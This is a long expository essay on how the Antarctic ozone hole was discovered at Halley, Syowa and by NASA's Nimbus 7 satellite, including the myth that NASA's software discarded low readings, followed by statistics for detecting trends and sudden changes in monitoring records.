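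The backlog also helped. Shanklin thought that if he had processed each year's readings as they arrived, he would have compared them less with the distant past. Instead, he had recent and 1960s values in front of him, with a gap between them. People who collect weather data for forecasting rarely make such comparisons, because they need to know what the atmosphere is doing now.

Shanklin looked up the published readings from other Antarctic stations and found that most showed plausible decreases in ozone, but none was conclusive, because the records had gaps or the stations were badly placed. Halley had readings from every year since 1956, all made with the same type of instrument, and BAS had kept the programme going even though it considered ending it in the early 1980s.

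### Chubachi's year at Syowa

Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, reported low spring ozone before the British did. He spent 1982 at Syowa Station, at 69° south, where he hoped to follow ozone through the winter by measuring moonlight. On 4 September, total ozone was abnormally low. In an interview with Hayashida, *昭和基地でのオゾンホール観測* ("Ozone hole observations at Syowa Station"), he recalled that he and a colleague checked the instrument thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The values stayed low until 27 October. The October average for the previous 18 years had been 340 Dobson units (DU).

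Chubachi presented his results at a conference in Greece in September 1984. According to a reader's comment on RealClimate, people there told him to check his calibration. He also published the results that December, a few weeks before *Nature* received the British paper. The abstract of Chubachi (1984), *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station*, describes a rise from 240 to 380 DU within 34 hours on 28 October, when the stratosphere suddenly warmed, but it doesn't mention a long-term decline.

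This emphasis made sense at the time, because ozone at a single station usually changes when different air arrives. Iwasaka (2014), in *オゾンホール* ("Ozone hole"), explains that researchers used ozone mainly to trace the movement of air. The Japanese programme was designed to study sudden warmings, and Chubachi had only one unusual spring to report. Farman had dismissed a single low October at Halley for the same reason.

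Chubachi also didn't know that Halley's readings could support his finding. In the conference paper, *A Special Ozone Observation at Syowa Station, Antarctica* (1985), he wrote that only two stations in Antarctica, Syowa and the South Pole, were measuring ozone. BAS had not sent the Halley readings to the world data centre in Canada, so they weren't in its published volumes. The British team was the first to show that the low values, which Chubachi had reported before anyone else, were part of a long decline.

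### What destroyed the ozone

The Halley record showed that ozone was falling, but the team had no measurements of the chlorine above the station. To connect the loss with CFCs, they plotted both on one graph, which *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* reproduces. They turned the CFC scale upside down and adjusted it until the CFC values seemed to match the fall in ozone. Shanklin later said that perhaps they shouldn't have done this. The match was weak evidence, because anything that had risen steadily over the same years would have fitted too.

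To explain the ozone loss, the team proposed that extreme cold, lasting from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox, made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, mainly because chlorine altered the balance between two nitrogen oxides. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues suggested a different mechanism, in which chlorine from CFCs is mostly held in harmless compounds until reactions on the surfaces of clouds in the very cold stratosphere release it. The chlorine then destroys ozone when the sun returns.

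*Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, describes two rival theories. One was that the air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring instead of sinking, bringing up ozone-poor air from below. Farman objected that winds and temperatures had not shifted during the years of steep decline. The other theory was that high solar activity produced nitrogen oxides far above the ozone layer, which then sank into it and destroyed ozone. Solar activity rises and falls about every 11 years. Shanklin pointed out that the Halley record covered more than one such cycle, which should have ruled out this explanation, whereas the satellite researchers were using a much shorter record.

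The theories also predicted different gases in the ozone hole. If the solar theory was right, the hole should contain a lot of nitrogen oxides. If chlorine was responsible, the hole should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, and few nitrogen oxides, because these turn active chlorine back into harmless compounds.

In August and September 1987, American agencies and their partners sent two aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile to investigate the ozone hole. Tuck (2017), in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*, recalls that the campaign involved more than 200 people and cost about $15 million. One aircraft, the ER-2, made 12 flights and could sample air inside the hole at about 18 km. On the first flight, the pilot met stratospheric clouds and had to turn back when the temperature reached −90°C, because the fuel would begin to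 freeze.

NOAA's *ER-2 & DC-8 Aircraft Mission To Investigate Antarctic Ozone* shows the most telling evidence, a side-by-side comparison of two flights. On 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65°, but ozone was still about the same on both sides of that line. By 16 September, ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. The chlorine was there first, and the ozone disappeared after the sun returned. This was much stronger evidence than the 1985 graph because the two substances varied together from place to place within a single flight, as well as over time.

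Inside the hole, chlorine monoxide was more than 100 times as abundant as at middle latitudes, and ozone was disappearing at a rate consistent with that amount. Nitrogen oxides were scarce, which contradicted the solar theory. The boundary of the affected air also stayed sharp for most of the campaign, so little air could have been mixing in from outside or below. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that weather and chemistry both mattered, because the vortex kept the air cold and isolated while chlorine destroyed the ozone in it.

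Researchers still could not fully explain why the decline had been so abrupt. Chlorine had roughly doubled in about 15 years, but most of the ozone loss came after 1979. One suggestion was that ozone falls quickly once chlorine passes a threshold. While chlorine is scarce, there are enough nitrogen oxides to convert the released chlorine back into harmless compounds. Once hydrogen chloride, one of those compounds, exceeds half the amount of nitrogen oxides, some of the released chlorine stays active and destroys ozone. A steady rise in CFCs could then have had little effect for years before causing a sudden loss, but nobody had yet tested this with a quantitative model.

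By 1995, laboratory work and further observations had established chlorine from CFCs as the main cause of the ozone loss. *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (Jones and Shanklin, 1995) reported that October ozone there was still falling and that the loss now lasted into January and February.

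## Did NASA's software throw away the ozone hole?

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since late 1978, yet British scientists were the first to report the ozone hole. According to a popular story, NASA had programmed its computers to discard very low readings as errors, so they discarded the evidence of the hole every spring. In this story, NASA found the hole only when its scientists went back to the old data because of the British paper.

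Students still learn this version. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a chapter of a science course, says that NASA told its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range so that it could keep up with the data, and then invites students to advise NASA. The story appeals partly because it contrasts a patient man using an old instrument with an expensive satellite. In The Week's obituary *Joseph Farman, 1930–2013*, a superior asks Farman why he bothers to record data by hand when satellites do it automatically, and two years later Farman's data reveal the hole.

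Statisticians blamed "robust" statistics, methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Friedrich Pukelsheim, a mathematician at the University of Augsburg, heard this several times, but nobody could give him any facts. He found the story in a German newspaper and asked the reporter for details, but she no longer had the material. He described his search in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990) and printed a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team.

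McPeters called the story a myth. He wrote that it began when an interviewer on the television programme NOVA asked one of his colleagues why NASA hadn't discovered the hole first. The colleague wasn't involved in processing the ozone data at the time, and his answer was wrong. The software kept every reading and put a quality flag on the doubtful ones.

McPeters was defending his own team, but Farman, one of its sharpest critics, agreed with him on this. Gavin Schmidt (2017) reconstructed the events in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* after telling the popular story many times himself. Schmidt also worked for NASA, but a reader of his piece added long extracts from Farman's British Library interview. In it, Farman was scathing about how NASA had handled the data but accepted that "at least they didn't delete it".

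### How the satellite measured ozone

The satellite, Nimbus 7, carried two instruments that measured total ozone. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped it across the world, and SBUV also estimated how much ozone lay at different heights. Both measured ultraviolet sunlight that had passed down through the ozone layer and scattered off the air or the ground back up to the satellite. When there is less ozone, more of this light returns.

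The brightness of the light isn't enough to calculate the amount of ozone, because brightness also depends on how the ozone is spread over different heights. A program that calculated both the amount and the spread from the light alone would turn small measurement errors into large errors in ozone. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the NASA data, explain that the team therefore gave the program 21 standard profiles, each showing a typical distribution of ozone by height. Scientists had built these from balloon measurements at lower altitudes and other kinds of data higher up. The total ozone in the profiles ranged from 200 to 650 DU.

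The program estimated ozone by comparing the observed light with the light expected from these profiles. As an invented example, if a 300 DU profile would return 80 units of light and a 250 DU profile 100, a measurement of 90 units would mean roughly 275 DU. The program had no profiles below 200 DU, so its estimates became less reliable the further ozone fell below that level. It flagged anything under 180 DU as a possible error.

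McPeters considered this limit reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, too many to inspect individually, and faults in encoding or transmission were bound to make some of them wrong. Random noise also had more effect when the sun was low, as it is over Antarctica in early spring, so there was already reason to distrust an odd reading from there.

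### Why the filter flagged the readings that were new

The 180 DU limit lay below every reliable measurement on record, so a reading below it was either wrong or a sign that ozone was lower than anyone had reliably measured. As long as ozone stayed above 180 DU, every flagged reading was an error, and people had good reason to treat flags as a sign of errors. When ozone did fall below 180 DU, the program flagged the accurate readings and would have passed a faulty one of 300 DU.

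Any filter that uses past values as its limits has this weakness, whether it checks ozone readings or an AI system's answers. NOAA's rules for Mauna Loa largely avoid it by testing whether the readings are steady.

Leaving out the flagged readings can also make a real decline look smaller. Suppose five readings from one area are 150, 160, 170, 190 and 200 DU, and the three lowest are flagged. The average of all five is 174 DU, but the average without the flagged readings is 195 DU.

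But the number of flags is informative. Suppose a program checks 10,000 readings a day and normally flags 10. If these are unrelated errors, the daily number will stay between about 4 and 16 on most days. If the program flags 3,000 one day, unrelated errors can't explain it, so the count is a warning even if nobody yet trusts any of those readings.

Either a change in the atmosphere or a broken instrument could produce 3,000 flagged readings at once. The locations of the flagged readings help distinguish the two. Dirt on the optics should affect readings from everywhere, whereas a real loss of ozone over Antarctica should affect only readings from there. A fault that appears only when the sun is low could produce the same pattern, but then readings taken under an equally low sun in the far north should look wrong too.

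The flags also missed any decline that stayed above 180 DU, which helps to explain why NASA did not notice the ozone loss sooner. A fall from 300 to 190 DU would have produced no flags. In his interview with Shanklin, Norton was puzzled that the satellite data showed low ozone in earlier years but NASA had not identified the problem until the summer of 1984. The reason may be that, according to McPeters's letter, ozone first fell below 180 DU in 1983. Pawan Bhartia, McPeters's colleague, told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that there had been hints in 1981. To see them, someone would have had to compare one October with another, as Shanklin did with the Halley readings.

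An even earlier puzzle arose in the winter of 1978, when Thomas Kleespies, a young programmer on the ozone team, plotted the places where the program had failed to process an older satellite's data from 1970 and 1971. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that the failures were mostly over Antarctica. One of the eight reasons for failure was an ozone value below a limit that he remembers as 200 DU. The senior scientists discussed his plot for most of an hour without working out what it meant.

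Kleespies believes he had seen an early sign of ozone destruction. This is doubtful, since October ozone at Halley still averaged about 300 DU in those years. Bhartia and McPeters confirm that the older satellite occasionally measured very low values over Antarctica, but nobody knew whether these were real or errors.

### From measurement to map

By the early 1980s the team had reasons to suspect its instruments. NASA had designed Nimbus 7 to last one year. Within a year of launch, contaminants had settled on the optics of both ozone instruments, and an international panel judged the instruments unsuitable for detecting the small changes scientists expected. In about 1983 the team found a way to correct the total ozone readings. It also had slow computers and no digital data links, so until mid-1984 it was processing readings nearly nine months after the satellite took them.

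The accounts differ on when the team processed the readings from October 1983. Bhartia and McPeters say June 1984. In his 1990 letter, McPeters wrote that the team processed and studied them in July, and Schmidt says the work started in August. All the accounts agree that the number of flags for low ozone then jumped and that the team investigated.

The team soon ruled out a fault in the satellite, because readings from outside the polar vortex were normal. It looked for measurements from the ground. Halley's would have been ideal, but they weren't in the world data centre's archive. According to McPeters, the only ground readings available to the team for that October came from the American station at the South Pole. That station had measured ozone since 1961, and NASA had long trusted it for checking satellites. It reported about 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180.

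The South Pole readings were wrong because the station's observers used the wrong wavelengths on their Dobson instrument from October to December 1983. The scientists responsible for the data withdrew them in 1986, calling them "erroneous and uncorrectable". In 1984, however, the readings looked more believable than the satellite's because 300 DU was the expected value.

The South Pole station sent its readings for October 1984 directly to the NASA team, and they agreed with the satellite data. In December 1984 the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague. Its title referred to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October of both 1983 and 1984.

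To map the hole, the team had to estimate ozone below the range of its profiles. It made new ones by extending the trend between the 250 and 200 DU profiles. For a total of 150 DU, the ozone in each layer is

ozone at 150 DU = 2 × (ozone at 200 DU) − (ozone at 250 DU)

For example, a layer that held 50 DU in the higher profile and 38 in the lower one would hold 26 in the new one. Balloon measurements later showed that these invented profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. But the errors in the maps were small, and later maps made with better profiles show much the same pattern.

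Bhartia showed the map for 1 October 1983 in Prague in August 1985. It showed that the low ozone the British had reported over Halley three months earlier extended across the continent. He also showed two maps for 3 October, made from data four years apart. Between them, ozone had fallen greatly over Antarctica but had not visibly changed at lower latitudes. Later that month the chemist Sherwood Rowland saw the results at a meeting in Salzburg. He borrowed an image and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November.

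The full satellite analysis, *Nimbus 7 satellite measurements of the springtime Antarctic ozone decrease* (Stolarski, Krueger and colleagues, 1986), appeared in August 1986. It used data that NASA had reprocessed with extra profiles for low ozone, and it showed a decline over several years across the polar vortex. Its values for October 1983 matched Halley's. In a summary from the same year, *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Stolarski noted that the hole looked much like the vortex and had clear boundaries. These features limited the possible explanations, and a single ground station could not have shown them.

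On the dates that Bhartia and McPeters give, the 22 months between the measurements and the first public map break down like this:

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Readings wait for processing | October 1983 to June 1984 | 8 months |
| Staff notice the jump in flags | June 1984 | Hours |
| The team checks the readings | June to December 1984 | 6 months |
| The abstract waits for the conference | December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 months |

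The filter caused little of this delay. Without it, the readings would still have waited for months and then conflicted with those from the South Pole. The jump in flags drew the team's attention to the low values.

### Shanklin's letters

NASA could have learned of the low readings at Halley much earlier. On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to Harry Bloxom at Wallops, a NASA site in Virginia. He reported ozone values around 200 DU and asked whether satellite data confirmed them. He wondered whether El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that had erupted the year before, might be responsible. On 29 November the head of balloon projects at Wallops replied that he had passed the letter to Alfred Holland, who worked on ozone measurements there. But the satellite team was at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that Holland contacted the team.

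Accounts of this correspondence have changed. Schmidt first wrote that the British letters had been sent to the wrong people, who never received them. He later obtained and posted copies of the letter to Wallops and the reply. Shanklin had told Norton in 1999 about the letter to Wallops and a single reply. In a January 2018 comment under Schmidt's article, Shanklin explained that he had also written to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center, and that this was the letter nobody had answered.

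Bhartia and McPeters argue that the letter to Wallops could not have helped in 1983, because NASA had not yet processed that spring's data. They add that 200 DU was not surprising, since satellites had recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970. The surprise was the long decline, which Shanklin had not yet demonstrated. Their argument is convincing for 1983, but in the summer of 1984 the Goddard team was looking for ground measurements and had only the incorrect ones from the South Pole. A letter reporting 200 DU at Halley would have given the team a reason to doubt the South Pole measurements.

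The unanswered letter went to people who should have been able to help. The analysis centre regularly sent BAS the times when satellites would pass over its stations. Observers made extra ozone measurements at those times, and BAS telexed the results so that scientists could check the satellites. Halley's readings, however, were missing from the archive that the Goddard team used. No account records whether the measurements for October 1983 reached the centre, or what its staff did with them.

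### Farman's complaint and NASA's reply

Farman objected that nobody paid attention to the flags. He recalled that NASA was flagging "something like seventy per cent" of the October data and that nobody was told. He said someone had forgotten to write a message stating how much data the program had set aside that month. It infuriated him that NASA would spend millions of dollars launching an instrument but not pay one person's salary to look at the results.

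Bhartia and McPeters give a very different account. They write that NASA's data managers normally track anomalies and report them to the scientists, and that in this case they found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They attribute the delay of a few months to a lack of validation data, and call such a delay common practice when satellites produce strange results.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Within hours" can only mean within hours of processing, which took place at least eight months after the measurements. Farman was partly right that nobody was told, because scientists outside NASA had no way of knowing about the flags. If NASA had published the number of flags each month, BAS could have asked about it.

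His figure of 70% is harder to assess. It is plausible for readings over Antarctica, where Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge a "large rejection of data" but give no percentage. It can't refer to the whole world, because the area south of 60°S makes up only about 7% of the Earth's surface. Farman was not at NASA, and some of his other details were wrong. For instance, he remembered NASA producing its maps in October 1985, but Bhartia had shown one in August.

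The abstract is the best evidence against the popular story because it was written at the time and doesn't rely on memory. It shows that the NASA team knew about the low ozone before the British paper appeared in May 1985. One reader of Schmidt's article wondered whether someone at NASA had seen the British paper during peer review. But the paper reached *Nature* only on Christmas Eve, so peer review could hardly explain an abstract submitted in December.

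It is less clear what finally convinced the team. In 1990 McPeters wrote that the team had carefully evaluated its data, found nothing wrong and decided to report them. In 2018 he and Bhartia credited the new South Pole readings. Both could be true, but in the earlier version the team trusted its own instrument even though the only ground data contradicted it. No account shows how soon the team would have recognised a decline lasting several years, rather than two unusual Octobers, if the British had not published.

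### Rules for automatic filters

NASA could correct its maps because it had kept the flagged measurements. A monitoring program needs to keep the original signal, here the brightness of the light, as well as the result calculated from it. The calculated ozone values depended on profiles that didn't fit the hole, so the team had to recalculate them.

*Monitoring programs should publish the share of readings that their filters reject*, broken down by place and month, so that outsiders can see where something has changed. This would have met Farman's complaint with little effort, and outsiders could have asked about the flagged readings without having to trust them. Programs should also publish the averages of the accepted readings, because a decline that stops just above a filter's fixed limit would not change the share rejected.

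*A person should review clusters of rejected readings.* Scattered errors are routine, but hundreds of rejections from one region in one month need an explanation. Someone also needs the job of finding the cause, along with the time and data to do it. The scientists who saw Kleespies's plot in 1978 recognised that it was odd and discussed it, but then moved on.

*It helps to have more than one source of validation data.* When two instruments disagree, people can't tell from that alone which is wrong, and they tend to believe the one that gives the expected answer. A third can settle the matter. The Goddard team might have found a third in Syowa, the Japanese station. Shanklin told Norton that he had seen low values from there in the archive's published volumes, but it isn't clear whether the readings for October 1983 were available by the following summer. Halley's readings certainly existed,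 and the team could have got them by asking Cambridge.

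## How long must a record run before a change stands out from the noise?

Keeling saw carbon dioxide rising after little more than a year of measurements, but researchers expected to wait ten years or more to detect the small fall they had predicted in total ozone. Statisticians can estimate such waiting times before a programme begins if they know how fast the quantity is changing, how much the readings vary for other reasons, and how far one month's deviation carries over into the next.

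### Trend, noise and autocorrelation

A trend is a steady change over a long period, such as a rise of 0.7 ppm a year. Noise is the variation left after subtracting the trend and the seasonal cycle, and the usual measure of its size is the standard deviation. About two thirds of seasonally adjusted readings typically lie within one standard deviation of the trend, and about 95% within two.

Deviations from the trend often last longer than a month. If a mass of unusual air raises one month's reading, some of it may still be there the next month. The autocorrelation, r, is the average share of a deviation that carries over to the next month. With r = 0.7, a month that is 1 ppm above the trend is typically followed by months that are 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 ppm above it. Such a run of high months can look like the start of a rise.

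Autocorrelated readings also contain less information than independent ones, because each partly repeats the one before. According to *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014), the effective number of readings is roughly the actual number multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between consecutive readings. The 120 readings in ten years of monthly data with r = 0.7 are therefore equivalent to about 21 independent ones.

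### The formula

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give the number of years of monthly data that people need as

n = [(3.3 s / w) × √((1 + r) / (1 − r))]^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, w is the trend per year in the same units, and r is the autocorrelation. A record of n years gives a 90% chance of detecting the trend at 95% confidence, which means that the same test would report a trend in only about 5% of records that had none.

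The number 3.3 comes from these two percentages. To estimate a trend, people fit a straight line to the readings. Noise changes the line's slope, and the standard error is the typical size of that change. Noise alone rarely produces a slope more than 2 standard errors from zero, so people report a trend only when the slope is beyond that cut-off. If the true trend were exactly 2 standard errors, noise would push the fitted slope below the cut-off half the time. For a 90% chance of exceeding the cut-off, the true trend has to be about 1.3 standard errors larger, or 3.3 in all.

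The power 2/3 comes from the way the standard error shrinks as the record grows. In a record twice as long, an error of the same size at one end tilts the line only half as much. There are also twice as many readings, which reduces the error by a further factor of √2. Doubling the record therefore divides the standard error by 2 × √2, or 2^(3/2), and in general

standard error = s × √((1 + r) / (1 − r)) ÷ n^(3/2)

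The formula comes from setting w equal to 3.3 of these standard errors and solving for n, which requires raising both sides to the power 2/3 because n appears as n^(3/2). A trend half as steep therefore takes only 59% longer to detect.

### Carbon dioxide and ozone

The yearly growth figures in NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* average about 0.7 ppm for 1959 to 1964. Taking 0.3 ppm for the noise and 0.7 for the autocorrelation, both illustrative values, the formula gives

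n = [(3.3 × 0.3 / 0.7) × √(1.7 / 0.3)]^(2/3) = 3.37^(2/3) ≈ 2.2 years

Keeling saw the rise somewhat sooner, which is possible because the formula asks for a 90% chance.

Detecting a rise takes less time than measuring its speed. After 2.2 years the standard error would still be 30% of the trend, so the data would fit any rate from about 0.3 to 1.1 ppm a year. Narrowing that range to within 10% of the true rate would take more than seven years, even if the rate never changed. The actual rate rose from 0.31 ppm in 1964 to 1.06 ppm in 1965.

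For ozone, Weatherhead and colleagues use readings from Tateno, in Japan, with noise of 3.1% and an autocorrelation of 0.32. A trend of 0.3% a year would take about 14 years to detect there. The global loss that scientists expected in the early 1980s was only about 0.1% a year. With the noise rounded to 3% and the autocorrelation to 0.3,

n = [(3.3 × 3 / 0.1) × √(1.3 / 0.7)]^(2/3) = 135^(2/3) ≈ 26 years

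By then ozone would have fallen by 2.6%, which is still less than the ordinary noise in a single month.

In Antarctica, October ozone at Halley fell by about 100 DU. If that took ten years, the fall was 10 DU a year, or 33 times the expected 0.3 DU. With the same noise, a trend 33 times as steep takes about a tenth as long to detect, or about two and a half years instead of 26.

Halley's observers could not have detected it quite that fast, because spring ozone varies a lot there and each year adds only one October average. With one reading a year instead of twelve, the 3.3 in the formula becomes 11.4. If the October averages vary independently with a standard deviation of 30 DU, a fall of 10 DU a year would take about 11 years to detect, and a fall of 0.3 DU a year more than a century.

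The British team needed fewer years of low readings than this because it already had a baseline. On the same assumption, the difference between the average of 16 early seasons and the average of four later ones has a standard error of 30 × √(1/16 + 1/4), or about 17 DU, and the fall was six times that. If the station had opened in 1980, the team would have had a few October readings near 200 DU and no earlier ones from Halley to show that these were low.

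### Choosing where to measure

The formula can also help people choose monitoring sites. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that a trend of 5% per decade in ground-level ozone would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim, in Tasmania, but 56 years in Samoa, where the readings are much noisier.

A noisier site can still reveal a change sooner if the trend there is stronger. In the paper's data on ultraviolet radiation, a trend of 5% per decade would take 17 years to detect in Tallahassee, Florida, and 20 in Detroit. But past ozone losses suggested that ultraviolet radiation would increase faster further north, and the trends expected at each site would take 33 years to detect in Tallahassee and 26 in Detroit. A noisier season can also be the better time to look, as the British scientists who looked for ozone loss in the quiet months found.

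These estimates are rough, because people planning a programme rarely know the autocorrelation well. If they estimate it from only two years of data, the 14 years for Tateno could be anything from 9 to 20. Five years of data would narrow the range to about 11 to 17.

### What a break in the record costs

If a station replaces its instrument without running the old and new ones side by side, the readings may jump by an unknown amount. People can then only compare readings taken with the same instrument.

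If a break comes halfway through the record, the slope fitted to each half has 2.8 times the standard error of a slope fitted to an unbroken record. Averaging the two slopes reduces this to 2 times. To offset the doubled error, the record must be 2^(2/3) = 1.59 times as long, so the 26 years for ozone become about 42. A break a quarter of the way through lengthens the required record by 32% instead of 59%.

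Ignoring a jump in a record can be worse than allowing for it. At Huancayo, in Peru, a straight line through the ozone readings from 1978 to 1992 shows a fall of 1.07 DU a year, more than four times its standard error. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a jump in November 1982, they found a sudden drop of 11 DU and almost no trend before or after it. They did not know the cause, but if it was in the instrument, the straight line would have shown years of ozone loss that never happened.

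Running the old and new instruments together for a time removes most of the uncertainty added by the switch, because it shows how big the jump in readings is. In an example with a ten-year record and a break halfway, if the size of the jump is unknown, the standard error is 1.8 times as large as it would be without the break. If a comparison establishes the jump to within a third of the random monthly noise, the standard error is only 1.2 times as large.

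A gap in the readings does much less harm if the instrument is the same before and after. Losing the middle two years of a ten-year record raises the standard error of the slope by less than 1% when the noise is independent, because readings near the middle have little effect on it. When the eruption of Mauna Loa stopped measurements there in November 2022, NOAA used readings from Maunakea, about 34 km to the north, until the following July. Any difference between the two sites would affect only about seven months of a record that began in 1958.

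Short gaps can still mislead anyone looking at a single month. In July 2008 the analyser on Mauna Loa was out of action until the 22nd. Carbon dioxide falls quickly in July, so the average of the last ten days was about 0.7 ppm lower than a full month's would have been, according to *Change Log and Notes* (2008), NOAA's list of corrections. That is as much as carbon dioxide rose in a year in the early 1960s.

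### Why more frequent readings don't cure drift

Measuring more often helps shorten the wait when the noise comes from random instrument errors, because these average out. It helps much less when the quantity itself varies slowly. Suppose a station takes monthly readings with an autocorrelation of 0.7 from one month to the next, then switches to daily readings. If deviations fade at a constant rate, the autocorrelation from one day to the next is about 0.99. The station then has 30 times as many readings but only about 1% more independent information about the trend.

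Taking readings more often doesn't reduce the error from instrument drift. If a bathroom scale reads 3 kg too high, the average of a thousand readings from it will also be 3 kg too high.

More readings could not have revealed the drift in the standards behind the Mauna Loa record either. Keeling and colleagues estimated that random errors in their daily averages were already below 0.1 ppm relative to those standards, so measuring the air more often would only have made their estimate of the wrong trend more precise. Even after repeatedly checking the standards by manometer, they warned that "no procedure can prove the absence of undetected systematic errors".

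A longer record doesn't separate a steady trend from steady instrument drift, because both grow in proportion to time. Drift of 0.1% a year could look like the expected global ozone loss or cancel it out, however long the station ran.

### Sudden changes and the CUSUM method

The trend formula is for slow changes. When a process may change suddenly, people usually want to know soon, so they check each new reading as it arrives. Factories began doing this in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's rule was to raise an alarm when a reading fell outside set limits, typically three standard deviations from normal. This catches large jumps at once but can miss small ones for a long time, because it ignores earlier readings.

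In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. His method is known as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its usual form for detecting an increase, the running total after reading number t is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the latest reading's deviation from the baseline average, in standard deviations. The total starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h.

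The constant k is usually half the size of the shift people want to catch. While nothing has changed, the deviations average zero, so subtracting k each time pulls the total down. After an upward shift larger than k, the total tends to climb. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long normal period from hiding a later change.

A lecture by Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control* gives a simulated run with k = 0.25 and h = 5.6, in which the average rises by 0.45 standard deviations from reading 11 onwards. The totals here start at reading 7 and sometimes differ slightly from the sums of the rounded deviations.

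| Reading | Deviation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at the third reading after the change. No single reading reaches 3, so Shewhart's rule would have missed the change. But the alarm came this quickly by luck, because readings 8 to 10 were high before anything had changed. With these settings, an approximation in the lecture gives an average delay of about 22 readings for a shift of this size. CUSUM also estimates the change-point as the reading after the last zero, which here is reading 8, three readings too early.

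### False alarms against delay

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with a simulated shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gives a false alarm at reading 112.

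The delay in detecting a sudden change depends on how many readings are needed and how often people take them. Sixty readings take two months at one a day and one second at 60 a second. Measuring more often can therefore help people detect the change much sooner, provided that the noise in successive readings is independent.

Statisticians have worked out how good this trade-off can be. If a rule gives one false alarm in every A readings on average, and the shift is d standard deviations, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

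delay ≈ ln(A) ÷ (d² / 2)

when A is large. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that CUSUM achieves this if its users know the size of the shift in advance. For a shift of half a standard deviation and one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the formula gives a delay of about 55 readings. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 adds only 18 more. But halving the shift quadruples the delay, so small changes cost far more time than strict control of false alarms does.

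Autocorrelation makes these calculations unreliable. Bourazas gives a CUSUM rule that should produce one false alarm in every 200 readings but produces one in every 38 when the autocorrelation is 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent.

### Watching many quantities at once

The rule above detects only increases, so people run a second rule alongside it to detect decreases. If each gives a false alarm once in 200 readings, together they give one about every 100.

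False alarms become more likely as a programme tracks more quantities. Suppose it tracks 20 independent quantities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 quantities, it is over 99%. If a report mentions only the quantity that set off the alarm, a coincidence can look like strong evidence.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of quantities. Each of the 20 quantities is then allowed a 0.25% chance instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm stays just below 5%. The correction also slows detection. For 100 quantities, each rule has to give false alarms 100 times less often, which by the delay formula adds about 37 readings to the time needed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

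The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported changes that are false, rather than the chance of any false report. Both corrections use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a deviation at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. Suppose the four smallest p-values among 20 quantities are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and all the others are above 0.1. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so only the smallest passes. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, then 0.0075, then 0.01, and so on. It accepts every p-value up to the largest one that is within its limit, so here it reports four changes.

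That correction was designed for a single set of tests, but a monitoring programme keeps testing. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if nothing ever changes, a rule that gives false alarms at some average interval will still eventually raise one. The false discovery rate at that first alarm is 100%, even if it comes after 10,000 readings.

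One solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. For example, someone who expects to monitor for 1,000 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 5% can set the limit at 0.005% per day of expected monitoring. The limit still holds if they decide when to stop after looking at the data. A programme intended to run forever has no fixed limit under this method, so it has to keep investigating alarms with separate measurements.

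### Changes of another form

All these methods assume that people know roughly what kind of change to look for. The trend formula assumes a straight line, and Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may never follow one. A quantity that fell for ten years and then recovered could show no trend over the full twenty.

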